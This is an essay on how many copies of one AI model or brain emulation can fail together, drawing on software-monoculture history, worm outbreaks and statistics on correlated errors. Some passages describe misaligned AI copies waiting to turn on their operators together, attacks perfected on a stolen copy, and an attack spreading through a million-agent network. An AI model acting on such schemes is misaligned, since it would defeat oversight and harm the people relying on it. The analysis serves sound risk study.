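# Correlated failure in populations of identical copied minds

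## Copied minds and how they can fail together

Correlated failure among copied minds is the failure of many digital minds at about the same time and from one cause, which can happen because they all started as the same mind. These minds could be AI models, which companies already run in great numbers, or computer models of particular human brains, which remain hypothetical. Both are data, so whoever holds the data can start the mind on as many machines as they can pay for, and each copy starts with the original's skills and weaknesses. An employer of a million different people can expect a few of them to be ill, mistaken or open to bribery on any given day and can plan for that, but a million copies of one person might all work well for years and then all fail in the same afternoon.

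### Templates and copies

A *template* is a stored mind, and a *copy* is a running mind started from it. A copy shares the template's dispositions but has its own experience from then on. An *emulation*, or *em*, is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) explains that copying an existing em onto blank hardware creates a new one with exactly the same memories and mental habits, and the two diverge afterwards. How soon anyone could do this is unclear. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, relied on a 2008 technical roadmap whose estimates pointed to the middle of this century.

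Scanning a brain, getting the model to run and training it for a job only have to be done once, so each further worker costs little more than the hardware it occupies. Hanson also thinks ems could afford to save archive copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. New workers can therefore be copied from a moment when the trained mind was rested and fully briefed, instead of from the original scan.

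AI models already work this way. Training fixes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the provider then runs those same weights for many users at once. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), an essay on the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, notes that the running instances have separate contexts, share no memory, and often last only for one subtask whose wider purpose they do not know. They can still make the same mistake, and Anthropic gives this as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own judgment, since errors can "compound or be duplicated across conversations".

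### How many copies of how few minds

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. Competition favors these clans because an employer who can hire any number of copies of the best available worker has little reason to hire the second best. Wages also fall to near the cost of the hardware.

Hanson also expects, in *The Future of Inequality*, that a few clans will dominate each occupation, much as a few firms now dominate each product category. Losing one clan could therefore badly damage an occupation, even in an economy with a thousand templates. If three clans of equal size staff the control rooms of the electricity grid, a flaw in one of them disables a third of the operators. If all thousand clans were equal in size and spread evenly across occupations, losing one would remove only a tenth of a percent of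 them.

Shulman goes further and imagines an operator who saves an emulation's state at regular intervals, finds the state in which it was most productive, starts a new copy from that state for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. The same method can produce trusted officials. The operator subjects copies of one saved state to exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspects their software directly, and then copies the state billions of times to staff a military, a bureaucracy and a police force. After a short period of work, a new copy of the same state replaces each official before their ideology has time to drift. Shulman imagines as many as one such copy for every other resident.

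Shulman discusses political control, for good or ill, but not reliability. For reliability, the scheme looks close to the worst case, because the resets that stop the copies from drifting apart also return every one of them to whatever weakness the tests missed. He does suggest why such a weakness might exist. Under hard competition, an alteration that raises both productivity and the risk of insanity could become universal.

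Hanson replied, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that shared values would bring smaller gains than Shulman thinks. Successful species and firms tend to enforce shared values within a body or a team but much less across a nation, which suggests that shared values get harder to enforce as groups grow. Minds with identical values can still coordinate badly. A population of short-lived copies from one central em would also innovate less, because copies that adapt to different tasks may be unable to merge what they learned, and the em that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the savings that come from deleting and replacing workers, since an em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before anyone makes the copy.

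The history of firms and states supports Hanson, though Shulman could answer that no firm has ever been able to restore its staff to a tested state every evening. The dispute matters less for shared failure than it seems to, because copies need a common template, not common loyalties, to fail together. In a note added to his reply, Hanson grants that there will be some efficient scale of training at which all the workers doing a range of tasks are copies of one intensely trained em. He doubts that the group of copies will extend much beyond that. In *Cooperate or Specialize* he adds that em societies will probably be wary of clans that cooperate strongly with themselves, as modern institutions are wary of family clans. The worry there is favoritism, but a rule against it might also limit how much of one institution a single clan can fill.

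### Would copies of an AI be misaligned together?

An AI is aligned if it pursues what the people responsible for it intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Some alignment researchers argue that the advanced AIs in use at any one time will probably either all be aligned to about the same degree or all be misaligned.

The argument is mostly about cost. Training an advanced model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer who could afford the training can afford to run many copies. The developer will make new services by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model a little further on a narrower set of examples. Most other organizations will find it cheaper to license that model than to build their own. A government that insists on its own model will probably use a training method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers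 will also use the first system to help build its successors, or build them directly on top of it, so its faults will carry over. If this is right and the first system is misaligned, there would be no aligned AIs to set against the misaligned ones. The misaligned ones could also wait and turn on their operators together, so no small early failure would give warning.

Critics accept that AI systems will use similar algorithms but doubt that their alignment will be similar. They argue that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning, and that developers will fine-tune on different data for different jobs. One critic advises always specifying in what respect AI systems are homogeneous. A defender of the argument replies that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model only directs it to a task it could already do, without changing its underlying goals. This assumes that the model has fairly coherent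 goals of its own, which the defender admitted being unsure about.

Anthropic's experience gives the critics some support. The company writes that training Claude to show even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fine-tuning is mere pointing. But there is also evidence that models resemble each other even without a common base. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which language models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict for each pair. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a plausible contributing cause, which is that developers train their models on largely overlapping data. *Transfer* is the chance that a flaw that disables one template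 also disables another. If transfer between separately trained models is well above zero, it would be surprising if two fine-tuned versions of one model failed independently. But these studies measured wrong answers, and we don't yet know whether goals carry over in the same way. Until tests show otherwise, an operator would do well to treat fine-tuned variants as partly the same mind.

### Four kinds of flaw

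A *shared flaw* is a weakness that every copy inherits from its template. It can be a cognitive bias, a vulnerability to some kind of manipulation, a tendency toward psychological breakdown, or a software fault. These need different tests and repairs.

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, such as trusting a confident witness too much. Identical copies share the same biases, so asking more copies for a second opinion does not help. The copies also keep working while making these errors, so the resulting loss may go unnoticed for a long time.

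A mind is susceptible to manipulation if some argument, threat or odd string of input can get it to do what it would otherwise refuse to do. Copying makes such an input easier to find, because an attacker needs only one copy, perhaps a stolen one, to practice on. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that exact copies would let an attacker experiment until an attack is perfect and then use it on the entire clan.

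An em can break down without an enemy triggering it. It might despair on learning some fact about its situation, or it might wear out. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience until, after a few subjective centuries, they can no longer compete with younger ones. Copies that start together and run at the same speed would reach that point at the same time, except for any differences caused by their separate experiences.

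A software fault is a flaw in the code or stored data, such as a counter that overflows after the mind has run for a certain time. Engineers can often fix one without changing the mind's character. Fixing any of the other flaws means changing how the mind thinks or feels, and the copies may have opinions about whether to make that change.

None of these flaws does any harm until the copies meet a *trigger*, which is the input, event or elapsed time that turns the flaw into a failure. A template can work well for decades with a disabling flaw because nobody happens to say the sentence that triggers it. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the template has such a flaw and, if it does, a 10% chance each year that a trigger arrives. The chance of a failure in the first year is then 0.5%. Ten years without a failure should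 lower the operator's estimate that the template is flawed from 5% to only about 1.8%. A new tool, a new kind of customer or a new adversary can also make the trigger more likely, even if nobody alters the template.

### Three routes to a shared failure

In a *shared failure*, many copies fail from one cause within a short time. The simplest case is a single trigger that reaches every copy, such as a date, a news event, or a message that an attacker sends to all of them at once. The copies need not be in contact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, and distinguish it from cases where AI agents reinforce or pass on each other's errors.

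Those cases are examples of *spread*, in which one copy passes a failure to another through communication. Spread can be very fast. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment on networks of up to a million AI agents, in which one doctored image made an agent misbehave and pass the attack on during routine exchanges. The number of steps to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes about twenty steps and reaching a billion takes about thirty. A common template makes this worse because every copy that receives the attack is as susceptible as the one that sent it.

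The remaining route is a shared dependency, such as a host, power supply or login service. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a common tool interface, through which an attacker can compromise supposedly separate components at once. The minds may have no flaw, and even a population drawn from a hundred different templates still fails if its shared host does.

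An operator who confuses the routes to correlated failure will choose the wrong protection. Cutting communication between copies stops a failure from spreading, but it doesn't help if reaching a particular date makes them all fail at once. Using different templates helps against a common trigger, to the extent that triggers for one template rarely work on another. Protecting against a host failure requires a second host. Computer security researchers have debated much the same choices for uniform software.

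Real failures may also combine the routes. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied AI agents that wrote code over several rounds while a panel of other agents reviewed it. Working in groups cut the overall rate of security vulnerabilities by up to half. But the writing agent kept introducing the same remaining vulnerabilities, and once the panel had judged the code fit to deploy, it kept missing them when they recurred. Many of these blind spots, including one for a flaw that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors elsewhere, appeared across different underlying models. So the flaw was there before the agents interacted, and the interaction made it harder to catch.

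### A running example

In a hypothetical population of one billion copies of a single template, each copy loses on average 1% of a year's output to problems independent of the other copies' problems. Each year there is also a 0.5% chance of a shared failure that makes every copy lose a further full year's output. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has the data to estimate them for a real population.

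The population loses ten million copy-years of work a year to problems in individual copies, a copy-year being what one copy produces in a year. Shared failure adds an average of five million a year, but all of that loss falls in one year out of 200, on average. In the other 199, the operator sees a steady loss of 1%. In the year of a shared failure, the total loss is about 1.01 billion copy-years, a hundred times the usual figure. An operator who estimates the average annual loss from ordinary years will put it at ten million copy-years when it is fifteen million.

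## What computer security learned from uniform software

Security engineers argued over whether most of the world's computers should run the same software. They called such uniformity a monoculture, after the practice of planting a whole field with one variety of a crop. The best-known criticism of it is *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven security specialists on Microsoft's dominance of desktop computing. The trade association that published the report had argued against Microsoft during the US antitrust case, though it stated in the introduction that the views were the authors' alone.

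### The argument against Microsoft's dominance

Windows made up 94% of the consumer desktop software sold in the United States in 2002. Geer and colleagues point out that computers running the same system have the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker who finds a way into one has a way into nearly all of them. A worm, a program that copies itself across a network, then needs only one method of entry. In what they call a cascade failure, every machine the worm takes over begins attacking others.

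Keeping spares is the usual protection against breakdowns, and it works well when faults are random. Spares with the same vulnerabilities are no use against an attack that can reach them too. If an operator kept a hundred million idle copies of a template in reserve, those copies would replace any lost in a data center fire, but an input that disabled the working copies would disable the reserve as well. Geer and colleagues therefore wanted a variety of systems. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry, and that Microsoft should publish its interfaces so that other products could work with its own.

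Dominance also makes a product more rewarding to attack. The report leaves this mostly implicit, but Daniel Geer wrote in *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Microsoft security architect Dave Aucsmith, that Microsoft's near-monopoly of the desktop drew nearly all the attacks. Freedom to Tinker (2004), the blog of the computer scientist Ed Felten, distinguished two reasons why common products suffer more from attacks. Attackers prefer them because there is more to gain, and an infection spreads faster because each attempt is more likely to reach a machine that runs the product.

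### What the worms showed

The report followed recent worm outbreaks. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*. Slammer, in January 2003, spread far faster. It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic caused canceled flights and cash machine failures. Microsoft had released a patch, a small correction to the software, six months earlier.

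Slammer sent itself to random internet addresses. About 75,000 of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so it took around 57,000 tries on average to reach one. In the early phase, an infected machine averaged about 4,000 tries a second and would find a new victim about every 14 seconds. Because each newly infected machine also began searching, the number infected should have doubled about every ten seconds. The measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds.

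This is good evidence that a common flaw can disable a population faster than people can react. Network operators began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it could. The outbreak is weaker evidence about the risks of Windows' dominance. Geer and colleagues wrote that Slammer and another worm, Nimda, had attacked millions of Windows computers, but Slammer exploited a database product that only a small minority of Windows machines ran.

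The Witty worm of March 2004 was further evidence that a worm can spread quickly through software that doesn't dominate the market. It attacked firewall software from a much smaller company, and only about 12,000 computers were vulnerable. Shannon and Moore (2004) found in *The Spread of the Witty Worm* that it infected most of them in about 45 minutes, starting the day after the company announced the flaw and released a fix. The owners of these computers cared enough about security to run a firewall. The worm overwrote random parts of each disk, and half the infected machines had become inactive within twelve hours.

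The Witty worm needed about six times as many tries as Slammer for each infection, which is a minor obstacle for a program that makes hundreds of tries a second. It also appears to have started from a prepared list of targets, since it infected 110 machines in the first ten seconds. A rare template would likewise get little protection from its rarity. Minds that sell their services have to be easy to contact, so an attacker may not need to search for them at all.

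### The case for one well-guarded system

In *Monocultures are hard to find in practice*, Aucsmith (2003) disputed that networked computers run "essentially the same software", and also disputed what his opponents meant by cascading failures. In his shorter reply to Geer in *Monoculture*, he argued that running several systems raises an organization's costs, because it must buy, maintain and support each one and write its own specialized programs separately for each. He pointed out that airlines standardize their fleets to save money, even though a design defect could then ground every plane. He also argued that living things share basic chemistry and vary mainly in their defenses.

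The airline example fairly describes how one firm should reason. If its fleet is grounded, most of its passengers can fly with another airline, unless every airline has bought the same aircraft, which was the situation that worried Geer. Similarly, a company with a thousand copies of a popular template might sensibly accept a risk that a regulator considering a billion copies across the economy should not.

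Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, came to doubt part of its argument. Three years after it appeared, he still told eWeek, in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, that the danger had grown. But in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) concluded that protecting existing systems mattered more than diversifying them. He noted that the Storm worm had reached between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%. The machines ran the same operating system but had different firewalls, antivirus programs and patch levels.

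He also thought the critics had undercounted the benefits of uniformity. If everyone uses one system, the best experts can harden it by closing off its weak points before anyone attacks, and everyone benefits. Two systems run by less expert staff may both be worse. Even Geer saw some merit in this argument. His 2005 paper *monoculture on the back of the envelope* described two coherent policies: embrace uniformity because it makes risk management consistent, or avoid it in order to survive. He preferred survival. In the earlier exchange he had compared uniform computing to a single-crop farm that needs more pesticide and surveillance every year, with the labor of system administrators as the hidden subsidy.

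Schneier also objected that a few alternatives add little. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties of potato, while a business might manage two operating systems. During the original debate, the security engineer Crispin Cowan had argued in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* (2003) that an intelligent attacker can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort of defeating one, while the defender pays about twice as much to run them. A second system helps much more against random breakdowns. If two machines each break down on one day in a hundred, independently of each other, both will be down on only one day in ten thousand.

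Schneier went further and argued that a mixed network can be less secure, because an attack on any of its systems lets the attacker in. Whether this is right depends on which loss the operator fears. If the billion copies in the running example are split equally between two templates, each with its own independent 0.5% chance a year of a shared failure, the chance that at least one template fails roughly doubles, to 1%. The chance that every copy is affected in the same year drops from 0.5% to 0.0025%, and the average loss stays the same. The second template makes things worse if every copy knows a secret that one captured copy can reveal, but much better if the copies run hospitals and half of them could keep the emergency wards open. The failures may not be independent, however, since the two templates may share some flaws and an attacker with the resources for one attack may have enough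 for two.

### Which attacks diversity stops

In 2007 the US Air Force planned to put nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers, and it asked for advice on the danger. The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop of experts, whose findings appear in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*. They thought people arguing about the danger had been wrong to treat all attacks alike.

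A configuration attack exploits a mistake in a machine's setup, such as a password left at its default. Uniformity helps prevent these attacks, because experts can design one setup carefully and lock it, whereas a network of individually configured machines will almost certainly contain some that are badly configured. A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself, and uniformity makes it worse because every machine has the same error. A trust attack starts from one compromised machine and exploits its trusted access to neighboring machines. Diversity makes trust attacks easier, because the attacker can start with the weakest kind of machine and spread from there.

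They advised going ahead with the uniform desktops, reducing the trust between machines, and using software to introduce small random differences into each machine's code. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) likewise called uniformity with automated diversity a very sensible defense.

The advice depends on configuration mistakes being the main weakness, which the workshop's participants believed was true at the time but had no data to confirm. They also expected attackers to move to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone, which would shrink the benefit of uniformity. The random differences often work by turning a takeover into a crash. A crashed desktop is better than a captured one, but if a billion copied minds crashed instead of obeying an attacker, their operator would still face a shared failure.

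### What changes when the copies are minds

Copied minds share flaws to a greater degree than Windows machines did. Copies of a template start out identical, and a single company may run all of them behind the same filters and with the same instructions. That removes much of the variety that Schneier credited with limiting the Storm worm. Copies do differ in their later experience and current tasks, which might be enough to defeat an attack that depends on exact wording. It seems unwise to count on these differences to stop a more robust attack, especially if the operator resets copies to a common state.

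The fact that many attacks exploit people was an objection to diversifying software, but it also becomes an argument for diversity when copies of one mind take over the users' jobs. Attackers often got into computers by tricking the users, and a different operating system would not have made the users less gullible. But the users were millions of different people, so a trick that worked on one would fail on many others. If they are replaced by copies of one mind, the users become a monoculture too. Configuration still matters because each copy has its own permissions and tools, and an operator gains from having experts design one careful arrangement of them.

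Attacks on minds are also harder to block. Slammer entered through a network port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few important services used, so operators could block that port with little disruption. Moore and colleagues warned that blocking a widely used port, such as the one for web pages, might have done more harm than the worm. A mind that works by talking to people can be attacked through ordinary conversation. Its operator can screen messages for known attacks, but cannot block conversation without stopping the mind's work.

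The benefits of concentrating security work on one system carry over only partly to copied minds. One template can receive the whole testing budget, and a company that hosts all its copies can update them without waiting for millions of owners to install a patch. Geer and colleagues complained that many home users didn't know how to patch, and that operators of critical systems didn't dare to, for fear that fixing a known flaw in very complex software would introduce a new one. This is likely to be a worse problem for minds. The patch for Slammer corrected one error in handling incoming data, but a mind's tendency to believe confident liars may be closely tied to its willingness to take advice. Further training can change behavior well beyond its target, as Anthropic reports of Claude, and nobody knows how to remove a single disposition from an emulated brain. Replacing the running copies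 with a repaired version also discards whatever they have learned since they started. And a repair that reaches every copy at once can make them all fail together, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update in July 2024 left Windows machines unable to restart. Prospect's *When monoculture leads to monofailure* blames that outage mainly on uniformity.

One repair that works for minds but didn't for Windows is telling them about the trick. A copy that realizes a caller is manipulating it can end the call and warn the others. *Software Self-Healing Using Collaborative Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, describes the nearest precedent, a scheme that uses uniformity as a defense. Monitoring a whole program for faults slows it down badly, so each copy monitors only a small part. When one copy detects a fault, it sends the details to the rest, which then guard that part of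 their own code. In experiments with a common web server, each copy ran about 73% slower in a community of 15, but only 6% slower in the best case in a community of 15,000. *Homogeneity as an Advantage*, by Briesemeister, Dawson and colleagues, proposed a similar system.

A billion copies could divide the work of watching much more finely, but it is less clear whether they would notice the right things. The web servers checked for definite events, such as a program writing to memory it should not touch, while a mind that has accepted a bad argument may feel that it has learned something. If the template cannot recognize a certain kind of manipulation, none of the copies can, so asking them to vote on whether a warning is genuine would not help much. Warnings also take time, so they work against a swindler who approaches the copies one by one, but not against a message that reaches all of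 them in the same minute.

A warning may also spread the attack. A copy that has been persuaded could sincerely urge the others to read the argument that convinced it, and an honest copy would spread a harmful message just as effectively by quoting it in full. It would be safer for a copy to report only which conversation to cut off, and to leave the message to an examiner that does not share the copies' template.

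## Measuring how far copies fail together

An operator who runs many copies of one template needs to know how much a second copy's opinion adds to the first's, and how bad the worst years could be. Statisticians have a standard measure for each. A billion copies are far less safe than a billion different minds by both measures.

### Correlation and the effective number

Suppose two copies answer the same thousand questions and each gets 200 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 40 questions, because each copy misses about a fifth of the questions the other misses. If their errors match perfectly, both will be wrong on the same 200. Correlation, written ρ (rho), measures where a pair falls between these cases. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. A correlation of 0.5 puts the number of joint errors halfway, at 120. *Phase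 Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* uses a simple model in which all the copies share one outcome with probability ρ, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently.

Whether overlapping errors do harm depends on the job. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) consider two minds, each wrong 20% of the time. If the work fails only when both are wrong, perfect overlap raises the failure rate to 20%, from 4% with independent errors. If one error is enough to ruin the work, perfect overlap lowers the failure rate to 20%, from 36% with independent errors. Sharing a template is therefore bad for copies that check or replace each other, but can help when every copy has to be right.

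The *effective number of independent minds* is how many truly independent minds would give the same reliability as a given group of correlated ones. For N minds in which every pair has correlation ρ, it is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. It can be derived by averaging a group's estimates. If the typical squared error of one mind is v, squaring the sum of N errors produces N terms of size v, one for each mind, and N(N − 1) cross terms of size ρv, one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the squared error of the average, v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For independent minds, the cross terms are zero on average, so the squared error is v/N. The formula, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent minds whose average would have the same squared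 error as the correlated group's.

As N grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible and (N − 1)ρ becomes nearly Nρ, so the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Correlation ρ | 10 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
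| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A correlation of 0.001 would be almost impossible to notice in a team of ten, but it makes a billion copies only as informative as a thousand independent minds. Rewording the copies' instructions does not help if the error comes from the template. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) finds the same limit for AI agents that extract information from documents, and concludes that neither more agents nor more varied prompts can remove an error they all share.

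### What ten AI traders were worth

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the effective number for AI models that trade in prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy shares in possible answers to a question, and the price of an answer serves as the group's estimate of how likely it is. This works well when the traders' errors are independent and so cancel out.

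Each market had ten agents, all running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They traded on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. The agents traded one at a time, in random order, for three rounds on each question. An agent saw the current prices, gave an answer and its confidence in it, and bought shares only if its confidence exceeded the price. It spent more of its money when the gap was wider. Every agent started with $100 and kept its winnings, so those that did well early had more influence later.

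The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, while one agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, but ten independent traders who were each right 70% of the time would be right about 90% of the time by majority vote. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether the market had 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents, and the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48.

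The researchers also had models from four families answer the questions alone, with no market. The errors of two runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. For runs of different models, the correlation was 0.396. Ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones at the same-model correlation, and to about 2.2 at the cross-model correlation. These agents could not see each other's answers or any prices, so their errors cannot be correlated because they copied one another.

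Much of the correlation seems to come from preference optimization, a late stage of training that pushes a model toward answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the Tulu 3 model before and after this stage, and the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. Making Llama's word choice more random lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy, though increasing the randomness further made the answers worse. When the researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, the errors of honest and malicious agents became negatively correlated, at −0.33. So ρ depends on the instructions, settings and task as well as the template, and an operator cannot rely on a single measurement.

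The study's figures may be too high for other kinds of work. TruthfulQA collects misconceptions that models are likely to have absorbed from the same texts, and with only two answers to choose from, two wrong agents always give the same wrong answer. The formula also treats all traders as equal, although some traders in the market were richer than others. But the models were small, and there is evidence that larger ones overlap more.

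Beaumaster and Schrater tested newer models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two conventions about what a hint means, and the models had to infer which one from a record of the opening rounds. When the player had received a hint, which gave the models some evidence, GPT-5.4-mini misread the player 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 11%. But three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all misread the same player 16% of the time, and three copies of Opus 5.5 still did so 9% of the time. If the copies' errors had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%. Beaumaster and Schrater define the effective number slightly differently, as the number of independent observers who would all be wrong as often as all the copies are. By this definition, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini count as 1.64 observers and three copies of Opus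 5.5 as 1.11.

The better model made far fewer scattered mistakes but still made the ones its copies shared. At its highest effort setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as much text per answer but was no more accurate on these players, and its three copies were worth 1.10 independent ones. A buyer who picks the most accurate template may therefore get fewer errors but almost no benefit from asking a second copy.

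### Why a shared failure does not average out

The effective number describes how well copies can check one another. For losses, a theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve, is more useful. They wrote it for fleets of AI agents built on one model, and the proof is short.

Each copy's annual loss can be split into two parts. One is the loss from its own troubles, which averages μ and is independent of every other copy's. The other is the loss from a common shock, which has probability p of happening in any given year and adds M to every copy's loss when it does. In a large population, the copies' individual good and bad years mostly cancel out, but the shock raises the average loss by M however many copies there are. A very large population therefore loses about μ per copy in an ordinary year and about μ + M in a year with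 a shock.

*Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst fraction q of years. If shocks are no more common than q, those worst years include every year with a shock, and ordinary years fill the remaining places. The expected shortfall is then

μ + Mp/q

compared with an average annual loss of μ + Mp. Population size appears in neither expression. The copies do not have to suffer equally for this to hold, as long as their average exposure to the shock does not shrink toward zero as the population grows. Nagaraj and Lee checked the result by simulating fleets of up to 2,048 agents. With one set of made-up numbers the formula gave 0.750 and the simulation 0.752.

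In the running example, μ is 1% of a year's output, M is 100%, p is 0.5%, and the operator looks at the worst 1% of years. The average annual loss is 1.5%. Over 10,000 years, the worst 1% are 100 years. About 50 of them contain a shared failure and lose 101% each (the loss can exceed a year's output if the copies are still out of action when the next year begins). The other 50 are ordinary years and lose about 1% each. The average over all 100 is 51%. Without shared failures, it would be about 1%.

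The more uneven the copies' individual losses are, the more copies it takes for those losses to average out. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of losing the whole year and otherwise loses nothing. Without a shared failure, the average loss over the worst 1% of years would be about 4.4% for a hundred copies, 1.3% for ten thousand, and barely more than 1% for a billion. With the shared failure, the figures are 53%, 51% and 51%. Adding copies removes nearly all the risk from individual failures but does not reduce the risk from the shared one. The annual losses of any two copies in this population have a correlation of about 0.33, so by the formula for the effective number, the average loss of a billion copies varies from year to year as much as that of three independent minds.

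An operator who uses a different measure of risk could miss all of this. Many firms use the loss they will exceed in only one year out of 100. Here that loss is about 1%, because a shared failure happens once in 200 years and falls beyond the cutoff.

The 51% expected shortfall depends on the assumed 0.5% annual chance of a shared failure. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected shortfall drops to 11%, and if it is 1%, it rises to 101%. Nagaraj and Lee also describe their own numbers as illustrative and leave estimating real ones as an open problem. Their simple model leaves out the copies' effects on each other. An extended version adds a fraction of the others' average loss to each agent's loss. If that fraction is one half, both the average loss and the expected shortfall double, before accounting for whether an infection spreads through the whole network.

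### How to measure it

To estimate ρ, an operator can give many copies the same situations, mark each response right or wrong, calculate the correlation for each pair of copies, and average the results. The test need not be huge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026), nine AI models judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, and the estimate of the models' effective number settled after about 200 pairs.

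Repeating the same situation shows whether copies' errors are random or systematic. Suppose two templates are each wrong 10% of the time. Copies of the first have an independent 10% chance of error on every question, while copies of the second are always wrong on the same tenth of the questions and right on the rest. Both templates would get about the same score on a test that asks each question once, but three copies of the first would all be wrong on about one question in a thousand, compared with one in ten for three copies of the second.

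The operator should also vary the context, because copies at work have different histories, instructions and recent conversations. A failure that disappears when the wording changes is less of a threat than one that persists. In the Hanabi tests, when a player had received no hint, most copies guessed the convention that came first in the instructions. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the two labels' definitions, the guesses mostly followed the label, so this shared error had little to do with the game. But their copies still overlapped heavily on the players who had received hints. In Kohli's tests, rewording the question or reversing the order of the answers left the effective number of the nine models almost unchanged, between 2.15 and 2.18. For an emulation, the variations would have to include fatigue, mood, and how long the copy has run since it left the template.

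Some questions are hard for everyone, so even unrelated minds make errors on the same ones. Beaumaster and Schrater estimated that difficulty alone accounted for most of the overlap. Copies of Opus 5.5 still failed together 1.66 times as often as expected from difficulty alone, while copies of GPT-5.4-mini showed no such excess. Total risk includes both parts, but only the excess is a reason to expect a different template to do better. Correlations also vary by task. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.69 between different models, well above the 0.396 that Begin and colleagues found.

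The tests are worth running first without communication between copies and then with it. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), agents that worked on the same task without seeing each other's output still failed together so often that a second instance of the same model "buys almost no independent evidence". Communication can reduce independence further. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents were worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they revised their answers separately.

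### Agreement is not reliability

A thousand copies may agree only because they started as the same mind, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same answer from a thousand employees working independently. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a shared failure among copies looks just like corroboration, and advises treating unanimous agreement on a new or ambiguous question as a possible warning sign.

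*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding 2026) analyzed tests that put each question to a model 50 times. On most questions in a graduate-level science set, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Even agreement between different models is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

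Step-by-step reasoning does not restore the value of agreement. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made them wrong less often, but when two runs were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 30% to 49% for the larger model. An operator could easily mistake this increase for growing confidence. Agreement still carries some information, since questions with more agreement had more right answers in Ding's data. But only a check against known answers can show how much.

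### Ordinary errors are a poor guide to attacks

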